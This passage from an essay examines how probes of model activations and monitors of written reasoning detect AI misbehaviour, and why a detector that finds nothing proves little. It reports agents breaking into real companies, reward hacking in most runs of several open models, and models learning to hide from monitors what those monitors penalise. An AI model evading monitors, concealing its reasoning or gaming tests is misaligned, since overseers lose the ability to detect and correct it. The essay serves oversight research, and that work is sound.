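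The probe's training labels came from a language model that read the conversations and answered a series of questions about each passage. The probe thus learned to reproduce a slow, careful reading of the text with very little compute. This makes it useful, but the results can't show that Beam's activations revealed harm that a careful reader would have missed. Researchers looked at passages that the probe had flagged but the labels had not. Many did seem harmful, but the researchers could see this by reading the text.

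Running both monitors helps only if they miss different conversations. The probe missed 5.9% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 missed 7.4%. If their misses were unrelated, only 0.4% (0.059 × 0.074) would get past both. If Kimi K3 missed every conversation that the probe missed, 5.9% would still get through, and the company would have paid for a second monitor that added only false alarms. A probe trained on labels from text probably misses many of the same conversations as a text monitor. Reading activations is more worthwhile when they contain information that the text doesn't.

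### When models write less of their thinking down

Written reasoning is still valuable evidence. Henry quotes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, in which the company estimates that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got in. That monitor wasn't running at the time. The company responsible made this estimate in hindsight, but it suggests that the agents' written reasoning was enough to reveal what they were doing.

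Newer models may reveal less of their reasoning in what they write. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to a monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do a calculation in its activations doesn't have to write out the steps, so it may write less of its reasoning even when it isn't trying to hide anything. The J-lens experiments found some of these unwritten steps in Claude, which suggests that internal tools could recover part of what the text leaves out.

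Training a model against a monitor that reads its written reasoning can also make that reasoning a less reliable signal, according to earlier research that Alfano and colleagues cite. The model may learn to leave out whatever the monitor penalises, so fewer alarms don't necessarily mean less misbehaviour.

A probe could also lose its value in this way. If developers trained a model to get low scores from a probe, the model might stop misbehaving, or its activations might change so that the probe no longer detected the misbehaviour. Alfano and colleagues are interested in using their probe's scores in training, but say it is an open question whether the probe would remain reliable. A developer who wants an independent check should therefore keep at least one monitor out of training.

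Goodfire tried to detect reward hacking from activations, whether or not the model mentions it. Its researchers wrote simple examples of code and subtracted average activations to find a direction associated with reward hacking. They then searched internet text for passages that strongly activated it. One described manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, and another described an AI system that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps. These passages have little in common with the original code except the idea of gaming a measure, so the direction probably represents that idea.

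Goodfire reports that probes of a model's activations catch reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning miss. If that holds up, it is the clearest practical advantage of internal readings over text. However, its significance depends on what counts as reward hacking. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs by three leading open models, and its examples range from copying a remembered solution to recognising an evaluation or reasoning about hidden tests. A model can reason about hidden tests and then solve the problem honestly. Its activations would contain the idea of gaming a test whether or not it cheated, just as a model can represent the idea of lying while telling the truth.

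### When the monitor finds nothing

The absence of an alarm is only as reassuring as the monitor is known to be good. Suppose that an agent misbehaves in a share r of its runs and a monitor catches a share c of those cases. If the runs are independent, then

chance of no alarm in N runs = (1 − r × c)^N

If a monitor catches a fraction c of misbehavior and raises no alarm in N runs, we can say with 95% confidence that the agent misbehaves in at most about 3/(c × N) of runs. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no alarms would be below 5%. After 10,000 runs without an alarm, the agent may still be misbehaving in up to 0.03% of runs if the monitor catches 90% of cases, or 0.3% if it catches 10%. If nobody knows c, the lack of alarms doesn't set any limit.

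The value of c also applies to only one kind of misbehaviour. A probe for cyberattacks can fail to flag an agent that is falsifying its accounts, and the probe's 93.1% is not evidence about that risk. Broader tools such as the J-lens could in principle reveal problems that nobody trained them to find. But the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in an activation, so an investigator who finds no suspicious words there has still not examined the rest.

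### Why deception detectors are hard to test

To measure c, researchers need cases in which they know the right answer. They can collect these for cyberattacks, but deception is much harder. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone on purpose. They argue that the field doesn't have enough examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest to test a detector.

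A model's false statement may be a mistake. It is a lie only if the model represented the truth and aimed to mislead. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked a real company, and after months of work Anthropic still couldn't say whether it had been dishonest or just biased. Researchers can't test a lie detector on transcripts that experts can't label as honest or dishonest, and real incidents often produce such transcripts.

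Wrong labels can make a worse detector look better. Suppose researchers label 100 transcripts as deceptive, but 20 of them contain honest mistakes instead. A perfect detector of deception would flag 80 and appear to miss 20, while a detector that reacts to any false statement would flag all 100 and appear perfect.

Researchers can label lies with more certainty by telling a model to lie or training it to. But a model that lies on instruction is doing what its user wants, so a detector trained on it may have learned to recognise role-play. Deliberately trained flaws can also leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, so a detector that finds them may miss flaws that weren't trained in deliberately. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several ways around these problems and judge them valuable but not sufficient on their own.

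An untested detector can still provide leads. If it flags a model's report that the tests passed, someone can rerun the tests, however accurate the detector is in general. But the company can't treat a low score as evidence that the model is honest.

### Who can look

Only Anthropic and anyone it gives access can take these readings from Claude. Customers receive Claude's text but not its activations, and Anthropic doesn't publish the weights. A business that builds an agent on Claude can run a text monitor, but it has to rely on Anthropic for internal readings. It can't use a probe trained on an open model, because a probe only works on the model whose activations it was trained on.

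This also limits how far outsiders can check Anthropic's research. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and ready-made NLAs for popular open models, so anyone can test whether the method works there. But when a result fails on an open model, outsiders can't tell whether the original claim was wrong or Claude is different. Nanda's J-lens experiments on Qwen, for example, had mixed results.

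Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to host independent evaluators from several organisations, who would verify its safety practices and report incidents. They would have access to systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If that access includes activations, the evaluators could repeat the Claude experiments and run the controls that Anthropic left out.

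### What should the field aim for?

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. With 2027 a few weeks away, the published results are well short of that. On the flawed model from the auditing game, an auditor with an NLA and no training data succeeded in at most 15% of attempts. Nobody has a representative list of real problems either, so there is no way to measure whether a method detects most of them.

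In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out a model's mechanisms in full. Instead, it would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and that suit its skills, and it would measure progress by experiment. Henry quotes the team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning the behaviours of large models acting as agents in complicated settings with long chains of reasoning. The Gemini probes are an example of the new approach, and five of the announcement's eight authors worked on them.

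Anthropic followed on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had mainly pursued a complete account of how models work, built from components people could understand. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. He gives the recent cybersecurity incidents as one reason, since investigators wanted to know what the models were thinking when they acted. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise from training.

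There is still a case for full reverse-engineering, because a probe needs examples of the problem and so can't cover a motive that nobody has thought of. A complete list of a model's mechanisms would let researchers check that no such motive was there, which is a much stronger assurance than a set of probes that detect nothing. Work towards full reverse-engineering has also produced tools that are useful in practice. OpenAI's researchers used one of these, a sparse autoencoder, to find the "toxic persona" without the labelled examples they would have needed to train a probe.

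A partial account of a model's internals can't rule out an undiscovered motive. If an autoencoder leaves a third of the variance unexplained, the motive may be in that third. Attribution graphs worked on only a minority of prompts even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far smaller and simpler system than the agents that broke into real companies in 2026. Supporters of reverse-engineering can reply that the field is young and that AI systems may soon do much of the work. Pragmatists answer that developers are deploying agents now, and that a probe that catches a known problem can be working within months.
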